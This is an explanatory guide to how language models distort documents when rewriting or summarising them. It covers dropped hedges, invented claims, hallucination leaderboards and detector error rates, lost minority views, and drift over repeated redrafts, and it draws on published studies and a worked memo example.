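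Two studies appear to disagree about whether a temperature of 0 is better for rewriting. In the overgeneralisation study described in the previous section, Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend 0 for important work. Belem and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 increased certainty distortion by 9–20%, depending on the model, and that most of the additional changes were towards greater certainty.

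Both can be right, because they measured different things. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for generic claims, the present tense and recommendations, and they counted a broad claim even if it was hedged. Suppose the source reads "The drug appeared to help the patients in this trial":

- "The drug may help patients" is broader than the source but no more certain, so only Peters and Chin-Yee's method would count it.
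- "The drug helped the patients in this trial" is more certain but no broader, so only Belem and colleagues' method would count it.

The studies also used different models, texts and starting temperatures. Peters and Chin-Yee had people label summaries of abstracts, while Belem and colleagues had a model compare single sentences.

A temperature of zero could make overstatement more common because the model then always picks the most probable word, even when its preference is slight. Suppose that, at some point in a sentence, a model gives "does" a probability of 55% and "may" 45%. It keeps the hedge in 45% of its rewrites at a temperature of 1, in 43% at 0.7, and in none at zero. Belem and colleagues didn't test whether this explains their result.

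A third study, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), found that temperature had little effect on faithfulness in general. People compared human summaries with those of five models at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, and preferred the human ones for faithfulness in roughly 70% of comparisons at every setting. The test used only 120 source texts and didn't separate errors in certainty from other kinds of error.

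There is no good reason to lower the temperature in the hope of keeping an author's hedges, and most chat users can't change it anyway. If someone asks for a claim list several times at a temperature of zero, the lists will also be nearly identical, so comparing them will show almost nothing about which passages are unclear.

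## Statements the source does not contain

A model can add a claim that is not in the source. This differs from widening a finding or dropping a hedge, which changes a claim the author made. Some additions are errors and others help the reader, so the two kinds need different treatment.

### Four kinds of addition

| Kind | Example from a rewrite of the buffer memo | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
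| Contradiction | "Timeouts fell furthest in run 3" (the counts show that it was run 2) | Correct it |
| Invention | "Each run lasted 24 hours" | Delete it |
| True addition from general knowledge | "Firmware is the software built into a device" | Keep it if readers need it, and mark it |
| Inference from the source | "Without run 2, timeouts fell by an average of 34%" | Show the working, and mark it |

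Maynez and colleagues call contradictions of the source intrinsic hallucinations and inventions extrinsic hallucinations. A contradiction is easier to confirm because one passage of the source is enough to settle it, whereas confirming an invention means searching the whole document and finding no support. A true addition looks just like an invention until somebody checks it against another source.

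Models can invent very specific findings. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes how Claude summarised his study of poetry workshops and claimed that poetry boosted memory by 27%. The study hadn't looked at memory, and he noticed the error only because he had written it. This single case doesn't show how common such errors are.

A false statement can also consist entirely of words from the source. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text in which goldfish weigh 1 pound and koi up to 2 pounds, summarised as "Koi weigh 1 pound". In another case, two neighbouring sentences described the song "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and the album *Hourglass* by James Taylor, and GPT-4o wrote that the song was on the album.

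A model could also easily invent a reason when rewriting the buffer memo: "The buffer should be on for the larger customers, because they have the most timeouts." The memo mentions the buffer, the customers and the timeouts, but it doesn't explain why the larger customers were chosen. Unclear documents often leave out such connections, and a model asked for smoother prose may fill them in.

### Whether to include the 34% figure

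The falls in the three runs were 40%, 52% and 28%, an average of 40%. Run 2, which had the best result, "may not count", and leaving it out lowers the average to the 34% calculated earlier.

There is a good case for adding the 34% to a rewrite. Without it, someone who reads "about 40%, though run 2 may not count" can't tell how much the doubt matters. Anyone can repeat the calculation using the memo's numbers.

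However, the author left open whether run 2 counts, and the 34% applies only if it doesn't. If the rewrite appears under the author's name, readers will assume that the author calculated the figure and perhaps prefers it. The figure also looks more certain than the two results behind it, which are 12 points apart. It matches the fall across all requests only if the two runs had the same number of requests. If run 1 had nine times as many as run 3, the overall fall would be about 39%.

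These objections are mostly about presentation. For a reader who has to decide about the buffer, it is worth including the 34% with the two falls beside it and a clear label:

> In three staging runs with the new buffer on, there were about 40% fewer timeouts than before. Run 2 had the older firmware, so it may not count. [Added, not in the memo: without run 2, the falls were 40% and 28%, an average of 34%.]

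The label belongs inside the brackets with the figure, because people copy single sentences into e-mails and slides, and a footnote or coloured text is easily lost. If the rewrite is an edited draft that will go out under the author's name, the figure should go to the author as a suggestion instead.

It is also best to infer no more than the arithmetic shows. "So the buffer works even without run 2" adds the claim that the buffer caused the fall, though it sounds like the same inference in plainer words.

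### How researchers count additions

Studies usually report one of two rates:

- claim rate = unsupported claims ÷ all claims
- rewrite rate = rewrites with at least one unsupported claim ÷ all rewrites

The claim rate (the share of claims the source does not support) can differ widely from the rewrite rate (the share of summaries with at least one such claim). Suppose ten summaries make ten claims each, and five of the hundred claims have no support. The claim rate is 5%. The rewrite rate is 10% if all five are in the same summary and 50% if they are in five different ones. A percentage for "hallucinations" therefore means little unless the reader knows which rate it is.

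### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, publishes hallucination rates for many models. Each model summarises the same set of articles. A detection program called HHEM gives every summary a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Articles that a model refuses to summarise don't count towards its rate, so Vectara also publishes how often each model answers.

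The first version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, from 2023, used about 1,000 articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the articles were short, with a median of about 217 words. By August 2025 the leaderboard's top scores were between 0.6% and 1.1%, too close together to distinguish the best models.

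Vectara replaced the articles later in 2025. The new set has more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields including law, medicine, finance and technology. Vectara classes about half of them as highly complex. One is a passage from a processor manual about the pins that set how a device starts up. It resembles the documents people need help with much more than a news story does.

The rates rose sharply. In the results Vectara published with the new set, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, had a rate of 13.6%. Several other reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, were also above 10%. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. All of the models named here now have successors. Rates were consistently higher for complex articles than simple ones, and generally higher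 for longer articles.

The results don't show why a small, fast model did better than the reasoning models. One guess is that models trained to reason may draw inferences even though Vectara's instructions include "Do not infer". If so, some of the extra hallucinations could be statements like the 34%, which are unwanted in a summary but not false.

Vectara changed the articles and the instructions together, and according to the website DEV.co the current leaderboard also uses a newer detector, HHEM-2.3 instead of HHEM-2.1. Any of these three changes could raise a score, so the higher scores don't show that models became ten times less faithful during 2025. To separate the effects, Vectara would have to make one change at a time and retest the same models. Scores from the same version of the leaderboard are more comparable, although a model whose style confuses the detector could still get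 an unfair rate.

Nobody outside Vectara can check the verdicts, because the articles are private, though this also stops developers from training models on them. Vectara ends its announcement by offering customers its detector and its "Hallucination Corrector", and high hallucination rates help to sell both. That is a good reason to ask how accurate the detector is, although it doesn't make the figures wrong.

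### What counts as a hallucination

Much of the evidence on that question comes from Vectara's own staff and their collaborators, and it isn't flattering to the company. For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues took 75 articles from the old leaderboard and ten models' summaries of each, and had people check the 750 summaries. They chose articles on which popular detectors, including HHEM, often disagreed. The annotators put each suspect passage into one of three categories:

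- **Unwanted:** the passage contradicts the source, or the source doesn't support it and it isn't common knowledge. "The Earth was believed flat" becomes "The Earth was flat".
- **Benign:** the source doesn't contain it, but general knowledge or reasoning supports it and readers would accept it. An article about the price of "Tesla's Model S" becomes "Model S is made by Tesla".
- **Questionable:** people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination. A train that was 2 hours 45 minutes late becomes "almost 3 hours" late.

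The "benign" category covers both true additions and inferences. The "unwanted" category also includes faults of scope and certainty. The flat-Earth summary presents a belief as a fact, and another example widens "Penguins cannot fly" to "No birds can fly". A hallucination rate can therefore include overgeneralisation and certainty distortion, so it is hard to add to separate figures for those faults without counting some twice.

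A model's rank can depend on which categories are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third of the ten models when Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted hallucinations, which were in 48% of its summaries. It came seventh when they counted all three categories, which raised the share to 82.7%. The percentages are this high because the researchers selected difficult cases. The 34% figure would also be hard to classify. It would count as implicitly supported under Ding and colleagues' scheme, an annotator for FaithBench might call it benign, and Vectara's instructions forbid it.

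Whether a rounded figure misleads also depends on what the reader needs it for. "Almost 3 hours" is harmless in a story about a late train, but in a report on a battery that has to charge within 2 hours 50 minutes, it makes a pass look like a failure.

Even specialists find these judgements difficult. Most of the FaithBench annotators were experts in hallucination detection, yet when they worked independently, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for whether a summary was faithful or contained an unwanted hallucination, and between 0.58 and 0.68 when the middle categories were included.

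### Errors in automatic detectors

Bao and colleagues compared detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of how often a detector flags an unfaithful summary and how often it passes a faithful one. Guessing scores 50%. The best detector scored 62.3% and HHEM-2.1 scored 55.3%. Most of the detectors' errors were failures to flag unwanted hallucinations.

Detectors do better on ordinary cases. Tamber and colleagues tested a range of them on FaithBench and three other collections, and the best, GPT-4o with a suitable prompt, averaged 77%. Newer models may well be more accurate, but these results show how unreliable this way of measuring was when many of the published rates appeared.

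Tamber and colleagues also built a better hallucination detector, FaithJudge. It gives the judging model other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the hallucinations. With o3-mini as the judge and nine marked summaries as examples, it reached 84% on FaithBench, compared with 68.8% for the best detector without them. This helps researchers test new models on articles that already have annotated summaries, but someone summarising a colleague's memo won't have any.

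### How false alarms distort a low rate

FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries (81.3%) that people had marked as containing an unwanted hallucination. It also wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 summaries (13.3%) that people had marked as faithful.

Suppose a detector with these error rates checks 1,000 new summaries, 50 of which contain an unwanted hallucination. It flags 41 of those 50 and 126 of the 950 faithful ones. The measured hallucination rate is 16.7%, more than three times the true 5%, and three-quarters of the flags are false alarms.

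In general, if r is the true rate, s the share of unfaithful summaries that the detector flags and f the share of faithful ones that it flags, the measured rate is

m = r × s + (1 − r) × f.

| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13.3% |
| 5% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 20.1% |
| 50% | 47.3% |

A model that hallucinates 10% of the time appears only a fifth worse than one that hallucinates 5% of the time, although its true rate is twice as high. When hallucinations are common, missed cases outnumber false alarms, so the measured rate is too low.

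These error rates come from deliberately difficult summaries, so the table can't be used to correct Vectara's leaderboard. HHEM flagged 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's summaries on the leaderboard, so false alarms can't have exceeded 3.3% of those summaries. But even a small false-alarm rate matters when the true hallucination rate is low. If the false-alarm rate f were 3% and s stayed the same, a model with a true hallucination rate of 1% would appear to have a rate of 3.8%. A gap of one or two percentage points between models on such a leaderboard may come from how the detector reacts to their style.

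### Google's AI Overviews

The largest recent count covers the summaries that Google places above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. A model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split them into separate claims and compared each claim with the text of the pages that its overview cited. It judged 98,020 claims in all:

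| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page supports the claim directly | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it only in broader terms or by inference | 4.4% |
| No cited page supports it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagree about it | 1.4% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that the study counts as unsupported (the rounded figures add up to slightly more). One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to the pages it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The last row is a milder problem, because at least one page supports the claim. Xu and colleagues label the 7.0% "omitted", meaning that the cited pages omit the claim, whereas an omission in a rewrite is something in the source that the rewrite leaves out.

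By the other measure, 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. An overview had about 13 claims on average, and if each had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, roughly 78% of overviews of that length would contain at least one unsupported claim. The errors were instead concentrated in some of the overviews, so calculations that treat errors as independent can overestimate how many rewrites are affected.

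False alarms seem to be less of a problem in this study. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts, including 60 claims it had marked as unsupported, and agreed with all 60. But they used the page text that the researchers' software had collected, so they couldn't have found support on pages it hadn't collected.

The software skipped social media and video sites such as Facebook and YouTube, which supplied about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches caused a different error, because Google takes current temperatures and forecasts from live data, and the cited pages had often changed by the time the software collected them. In the climate category, which is mostly weather, only 48% of the claims appeared to have support, compared with 95% in health.

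The choice of questions also makes a large difference. In 2026, the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews with questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's factual benchmark, and found that the cited sources supported only 67% of the claims. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reports that Google objected that the benchmark contains errors. This objection applies more to Oumi's figures on whether the answers were correct than to its figures on whether the cited pages supported them.

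Neither rate applies directly to rewriting a single document. A search system chooses its own sources, typically about eight pages, and combines them to answer a question. The person searching may welcome a correct fact that none of the pages contains. Someone rewriting a memo has one fixed source, and usually its whole text, so a missing page can't explain an unsupported claim. The material also differs. About half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sport, where the facts are usually easier to state than those in a muddled specification.

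One of their results is more likely to apply to both. The credibility of the cited sites had almost no correlation (about 0.05) with the share of claims they supported, so using a reputable source does not ensure that the summary is faithful to it.

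## Summarising documents that contain disagreement

A rewrite that invents nothing can still misreport who thinks what. Technical documents often record disagreements. For example, a reviewer may object to a design, two teams may measure different values, or a colleague may explain a result differently. In the buffer memo, a colleague named Priya thinks the cache caused the fall in timeouts. A rewrite can lose her view in four ways.

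| What the rewrite does | Example | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the minority view out | "Timeouts were about 40% lower in three staging runs with the new buffer on" | Nobody has suggested another cause |
| Averages two positions | "The buffer and the cache together reduced timeouts" | Somebody found that both helped |
| Silently chooses one position | "The new buffer reduced timeouts" | The cause is known |
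| Turns a named person's view into the document's | "The fall in timeouts was due to the cache" | The memo's author reached this conclusion |

The first is the hardest to notice because every word of it is accurate. Each of the other three contains a claim that isn't in the memo, so checking them against the claim list will catch them. Nobody in the memo holds the view in the averaged version, though it may sound the fairest.

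When a model picks one side of a disagreement without saying so, it doesn't always pick the side that most of the documents support. *ConflictScore* (2026) gives an example in which a model's answer made a single claim that one document supported and five contradicted.

A summary can also report a disagreement that isn't in the document. "The author credits the buffer, but Priya disagrees" misrepresents the author, who never says that the buffer caused the fall and may well agree with Priya. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) uses a model to extract views from the minutes of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. It guards against this error by instructing the model not to infer hidden dissent and requiring it to copy out the evidence for each view and the phrase that attributes it.

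### Minority opinions in public consultations

The largest study of viewpoints lost in summaries concerns public consultations, where an organiser may have to condense hundreds of comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions in the United States, with 300 people answering each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs, tipping and health insurance.

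To find out whether summaries represented people's opinions, the researchers had five models write 750 summaries. They recruited 4,500 new participants, who each wrote down their own opinion on a question and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on measures that included how well it reflected their perspective. The researchers used the ratings to train a small model that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion. Its scores had a moderate correlation with people's ratings, about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model.

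They used this judge to test 18 models, and looked at minority opinions in two ways. First, they had 1,000 more people give an opinion on two of the questions and say whether they thought it differed from that of most Americans. On tariffs, summaries scored up to 0.08 lower for representing the people who said yes than for representing everyone else. On how AI had changed their lives, the gap was about 0.02.

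The second method used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, such as the argument that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the rest. Randomly chosen groups of the same size scored only 0.001 lower, so the minority's small size doesn't explain the gap. The gap appeared in all 18 models, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040.

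One point on the participants' five-point rating corresponds to 0.125 on the judge's scale, so 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point and 0.08 is about 0.6.

Part of the gap may also be justified, because an opinion that few people share should take up less of a summary, and the summary will therefore resemble that opinion less. One of the unusual answers described using AI to help brew kombucha, and a summary for policymakers loses little by omitting it. To tell proportionate coverage from neglect, the researchers would have had to check whether each summary mentioned the minority position at all.

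The two methods also found mostly different people, with an overlap below 10%. Many people who believed they were in a minority held common views and expressed them hesitantly, for example by saying they weren't sure what tariffs would do. The researchers suggest that hesitant wording makes an opinion easier to overlook. If so, a mild dissent such as "Priya thinks it is the cache" is more likely to be overlooked than a forceful one.

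The order of the comments made little difference. The paper's test of GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model, on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, found no consistent advantage for any position, although the introduction names "order bias" among the findings. The number of comments mattered more, with summaries improving up to about 100 comments and then levelling off.

### Who disappears from a parliamentary debate

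Order did matter in a study of longer texts. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches from 2005 and 2006.

A new measure was needed because scores on the usual ones barely drop when a summary attributes a view to the wrong person. In a toy debate used to show this, John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls it a waste of money, and Ringo would rather have pastries. BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, gave a faithful summary 0.79 and a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions 0.72. A correct paraphrase scored only 0.62.

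They instead gave a second model only the summary, had it reconstruct what each speaker had said, and compared each reconstruction with the original speech. On this measure, the swapped summary fell to 0.50, below the paraphrase at 0.56. Three experts checked 30 of the reconstructions and judged 96% of them accurate and complete.

The summaries represented speakers in the middle of a debate worst. The small models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left many of them out and favoured the last speakers, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the first. GPT-5 showed much less of this bias. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" didn't correct it, and GPT-5's summaries became less accurate with that instruction.

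Hierarchical summarising worked better. In its fuller form it has three steps:

1. The model summarises each speech separately, under fixed headings: the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments, the proposals and a few quotations.
2. It combines all the positions into one summary, all the arguments into another, and so on.
3. It writes the final summary from those.

This reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models. With GPT-5 and the Claude models, the estimates imply that the earliest speakers lost a little and those in the middle gained. With the two small models, a shorter version without the second step was not enough and mainly helped the last speakers.

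The method did not remove two other differences. The summaries represented speakers of languages other than English less accurately, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Some of this may come from the translations, or from a measure that works less well in languages with little training text. The Claude models' summaries also included more of what left-of-centre parties had said. Phi-4's did too, but this became visible only once the hierarchical method had stopped it from leaving out so many speakers. For both the Claude models and Phi-4, the errors affecting other parties were mostly omissions rather than false attributions.

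The two studies' findings about order are compatible. One used short comments on a single question, many of them similar, so losing a comment from the middle of the list made little difference to the summary. The other used debates, in which each speech is long and has a named speaker. Minutes, review threads and reports with signed comments are more like debates, so it is worth asking for each person's position separately before asking for a summary. For a short document, the speaker column of the claim list serves this purpose.

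### Merging positions by an explicit rule

In hierarchical summarising, the model still determines how the positions are combined. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) remove that choice from the model in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. They tested their method on professional reviews of 914 films, with about 94 reviews per film. In the full collection, critics openly disagreed about at least one aspect of roughly 40% of the films.

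1. A model reads each review and records the critic's opinion of up to seven aspects of the film, including the plot, script, performances and pacing.
2. A program considers every possible set of good-or-bad verdicts on the seven aspects and picks the one that disagrees least with the critics as a group.
3. A model turns each verdict into a sentence, such as "The script lacks depth", and then joins the sentences into a paragraph.

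For the second step, let c(a) be critic c's score for aspect a, from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), and let w(a) be the proposed verdict, which is either 0 or 1. The program chooses the set of verdicts w with the smallest total disagreement

D(w) = Σ_c Σ_a |w(a) − c(a)|.

It ignores aspects that a critic doesn't mention, and averages the results if several sets of verdicts tie.

Suppose six critics praise the pacing and four criticise it. A verdict of "good" adds 4 to the total and "bad" adds 6, so the program chooses "good" and the summary omits the four critics' view. When the scores are simply good or bad, this rule amounts to a majority vote on each aspect, because nothing in it links one aspect to another. Aghaebe and colleagues nevertheless present it as an alternative to majority voting. A summary built this way can report that the performances are strong and the script is weak, but it can report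 that critics disagree about the script only if they split evenly.

The reported results are nevertheless good. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries on how well they covered the critics' opinions and showed their disagreements, and merging gave weak and strong models similar scores. Without merging, two small Llama models did very badly, and for one film both produced programming instructions instead of a summary. So some of the benefit came from giving weak models an easier task. GPT-4.1 may also have given credit for contrasts between aspects of a film ("strong performances, weak script") that are not disagreements between people.

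Two strong models, GPT-5 and Qwen3-14B, did about as well without the merging step when they were given all the reviews and asked to capture the full range of opinions. Aghaebe and colleagues also read summaries for 50 films themselves and found that GPT-5, working directly from the reviews, separated majority from minority views most systematically. Someone with a current model therefore has little reason to build the merging step.

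The rule would also do badly on the buffer memo. If the question is whether the cache caused the fall, Priya answers yes and the author doesn't answer. The program would ignore the missing answer and return "yes", which is the fourth fault in the table. The method was designed for many critics who all judge the same things, and few technical documents contain that many opinions on the same points.

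### Tying each sentence to its sources

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, keeps both sides of a conflict instead of merging them. The method is for summarising several documents at once:

1. A model makes a claim list for each document, with the source's exact words, and a program drops any claim whose words it can't find there.
2. The program groups claims from different documents that mean the same thing. Similar wording is not enough, since "30 killed" and "47 killed" look almost alike, so a second model checks that each claim implies the other. It also flags pairs that contradict each other.
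3. The program selects the most important groups. If two of them conflict, it keeps both.
4. A model writes the summary from the selected claims and ends every sentence with the labels of the claims it used. Each label leads back to a passage in a source.
5. Another model checks that the passages support the sentence. The program tries to repair a sentence that fails, and deletes it if two attempts don't work.

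Guan's example is a set of news stories about a drug recall. In one story, the company said the impurity came from an outside solvent supplier. In another, investigators from the US drug regulator had traced it to the company's own plant in Ohio. An ordinary model-written summary mentioned an impurity "linked to a third-party solvent supplier" but not the Ohio plant. It cited the story with the company's account, so a reader who followed the citation would have found support for the sentence and no sign of the dispute.

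Guan's system reported both sides of the conflict, each with its source, for 61% of 245 news stories with known conflicts. An ordinary summary did so for 18%. An earlier method, which also ties sentences to passages but doesn't compare claims across documents, did so for 22%, so the comparison step seems to account for most of the improvement. In a separate test, however, the system's contradiction detector found only 65% of the contradictions.

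Every sentence links to a source passage because the program deletes any sentence without a valid label, but as with a claim list, the passage may not support the sentence. The system cost about eight times as much as an ordinary summary and took 75 seconds instead of 10, though people could check each of its claims in 9 seconds instead of 31. The extra cost and time are worthwhile for a recall notice that somebody has to verify, but not for a summary that people will only skim.

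Priya's view would probably not count as a conflict under Guan's definition, which requires two documents to give incompatible values for the same thing, because the memo contains only one explicit explanation. Disagreements within a single document are often like this, with one person objecting to something everyone else takes for granted.

### Telling the model to keep the conflict

Most people who summarise documents with a language model will only write a prompt. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) tested four prompts on accounts of the Night Attack of 1462, when Vlad the Impaler raided the camp of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. The Romanian and Turkish editions of Wikipedia disagree on points such as whether the raid succeeded. The researchers extracted conflicting claims from the two articles, had a model summarise them using each prompt, and had another model score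 the summaries from 0 to 1.

| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise these sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict, attribute each side, do not resolve it | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the plain request, the model often used one side's version of events. The last prompt did best, but the two before it did nearly as well, so the table is stronger evidence that the plain request works poorly than that any particular wording works best. The test also covered only one event. The perfect scores mean little, because the researchers defined a neutral summary as one that reports the conflict and attributes each claim, which is what the last prompt asked for.

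*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* includes a prompt that is a useful template for technical documents. Its instructions are to give both versions, with attribution, when sources conflict on an important detail, and not to silently adopt the most repeated one. Repetition is weak evidence, since ten news stories about a recall may all rely on the same press release.

### False balance

An instruction to preserve every conflict can produce false balance, which means presenting a marginal view and a well-supported one as if they had equal standing. "Source A says X while Source B says Y" gives both views equal grammatical weight, whether B represents half the field or one person. Creanga and colleagues warn against false balance for claims that are demonstrably pseudohistorical. It is not clear how often models make this mistake unprompted. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) found that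 three small models didn't resort to false balance when users expressed doubt about settled science, but it tested single chat answers, not summaries.

*WARP* (2026), a study of how to summarise a community's opinions, includes among its instructions for judging summaries the sensible standard that readers should get a correct idea of how common each view is. By this standard, giving equal weight to a 10% minority and a 70% majority is misleading, but a rare view still deserves a mention.

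Frequency is a good guide for opinions about tipping. It is a bad one for technical objections, where a single person may have the decisive evidence. If nine reviewers approve a valve and the tenth reports a crack in it, the crack belongs in the first sentence of the summary. The amount of space should depend on what the reader would do differently if the minority were right:

- The view needs its own sentence if it would change the reader's decision. Priya's does, because if the cache caused the fall, turning on the buffer for the larger customers may achieve nothing.
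- A clause is enough if the view affects how confident the reader should be but not what they should do, as in "most of the reviewers preferred the second layout, though two found it harder to read".
- It can go unmentioned if the summary doesn't touch on the disputed point. The summary then mustn't say or imply that everyone agreed.

A summary should by default keep the source's own description of how much support each view has. The Federal Reserve's minutes describe this precisely, attributing views to "a few", "several", "many" or "most" participants. A rewrite should copy those words, because even changing "a few" to "some" makes the group sound larger. A model that adjusts the weighting to fit what it learned in training attributes its own judgement to the author. For an internal matter, it has no basis for that judgement, because no training text shows whether a particular engineer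 is usually right about caches.

A source can give a view the wrong weight, for example by spending half its pages on a theory that almost every specialist rejects. As with other errors in a source, the model should keep the weighting in the summary and point out the problem in a note. When there are several sources, there is no single weighting to copy, so the person asking has to tell the model whether to weigh views by how many sources support them, by the evidence for them or by who is responsible for the decision.

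The memo doesn't show whether Priya is alone or the whole team agrees with her, so "some disagree" and "a minority view" would both be made up. To include her view, the rewrite in the previous section needs only the short sentence "Priya thinks [the reason for the fall] is the cache."

Her sentence could also easily be cut if someone asks for a shorter version, and when several models rewrite a text in turn, each rewrite can drop views.

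## Redrafting a document over several rounds

People often ask a model to revise a document several times, for example to make it clearer, then shorter, then more direct. Each time, the model works from the previous draft, so the second round starts with any errors from the first. A change that looks harmless compared with the last draft can still take the text further from the source.

Here is an invented sequence for part of the buffer memo.

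| Request | Draft | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Make this clearer" | "In three staging runs with the new buffer on, there were about 40% fewer timeouts than before. Run 2 had the older firmware, so it may not count." | Only the separate counts are missing |
| "Tighten it" | "In three staging runs with the new buffer on, there were about 40% fewer timeouts than before, though run 2 had the older firmware." | The draft no longer mentions that run 2 may not count |
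| "Make it more direct" | "The new buffer reduced timeouts by about 40% in three staging runs, though one had the older firmware." | The buffer is now the cause |
| "Cut the minor details" | "The new buffer reduced timeouts by about 40% in staging." | The firmware and the number of runs are gone |

The second draft keeps the remark about firmware but drops the reason for it. By the last round the remark looks like a minor detail, and someone comparing only the last two drafts would probably agree to cut it. Checking the final sentence against the claim list makes its errors clear. It omits claims 3 and 4 and names a cause that the memo never gave.

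### A procedure for redrafting

1. Keep the source and its claim list in a separate file that nobody edits.
2. Ask the model for criticism before any edits: "List the sentences that are hard to follow, quote each one and explain the problem. Do not rewrite anything."
3. Choose which passages to change. If the problem is a missing or ambiguous fact, ask the author.
4. Mark the chosen passages and ask for new wording for those alone. List any words to keep, such as "may not count".
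5. Paste the new wording into the document, then use a word processor's compare function to show every difference from the source.
6. Check each changed passage against the claim list, in every round. If a claim has changed, go back to the source's wording instead of asking the model to repair the draft.

Criticism can't damage the document, and it separates faults of wording from gaps that only the author can fill. A good criticism of the memo would be that the "it" in its last sentence is ambiguous.

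The comparison in step 5 should come from software with a compare function, because a model's own list of changes is also generated text and may leave some out. If the software marks nearly every line, the model has probably changed more than it needed to.

None of the studies described here tested these steps together, though several provide evidence about single steps.

### What one round of editing changes

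In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o-mini, to use however they liked. Twenty-seven of the 55 relied on it heavily. The other 28 had it generate less than 40% of their text, and 12 people refused to let it generate any.

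The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written without a model had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. The lighter users' essays resembled those written without a model.

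This fits the advice to ask for criticism first, but it doesn't prove that the advice works. The participants chose how to use the model, and those who relied on it heavily may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

A second experiment looked at editing alone. It used essays about self-driving cars that 86 students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student wrote a draft, received comments from an expert and revised the draft. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from completing or expanding the essay to making minimal edits or correcting only the grammar. They could then compare each model's revision with the student's own.

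They measured the change in meaning with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. If e(x) is the list for a text x, a revision moves an essay by

e(revision) − e(draft).

The size of this difference shows how far the essay moved, and its direction reflects the kind of change. To plot the results, the researchers reduced each list to two numbers that kept as much of the variation between essays as possible, then drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' were longer and mostly pointed the same way. Even when told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar, the models produced shifts that the researchers considered worrying.

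The arrows can't show which claims changed, because an embedding also depends on vocabulary and style, and the models altered both. Even when told to make minimal edits, they used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns, while the students' revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. An essay's embedding could therefore move a long way even if its argument stayed the same.

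The opposite error is more dangerous. Swapping two words can reverse a claim while barely changing the embedding, because the text still covers the same subject in nearly the same words.

One of the grammar edits contains a swap like this. A student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. It also removed "perhaps" and added a remark about production costs. Someone proofreading the new version for grammar would find nothing wrong.

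The expert's comments may have made the results harder to interpret, since they covered content as well as grammar and the model received them along with the instruction to correct only grammar. However, the researchers report that the comments generally reduced the models' changes. The evidence that grammar edits changed an essay's conclusions is qualitative, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

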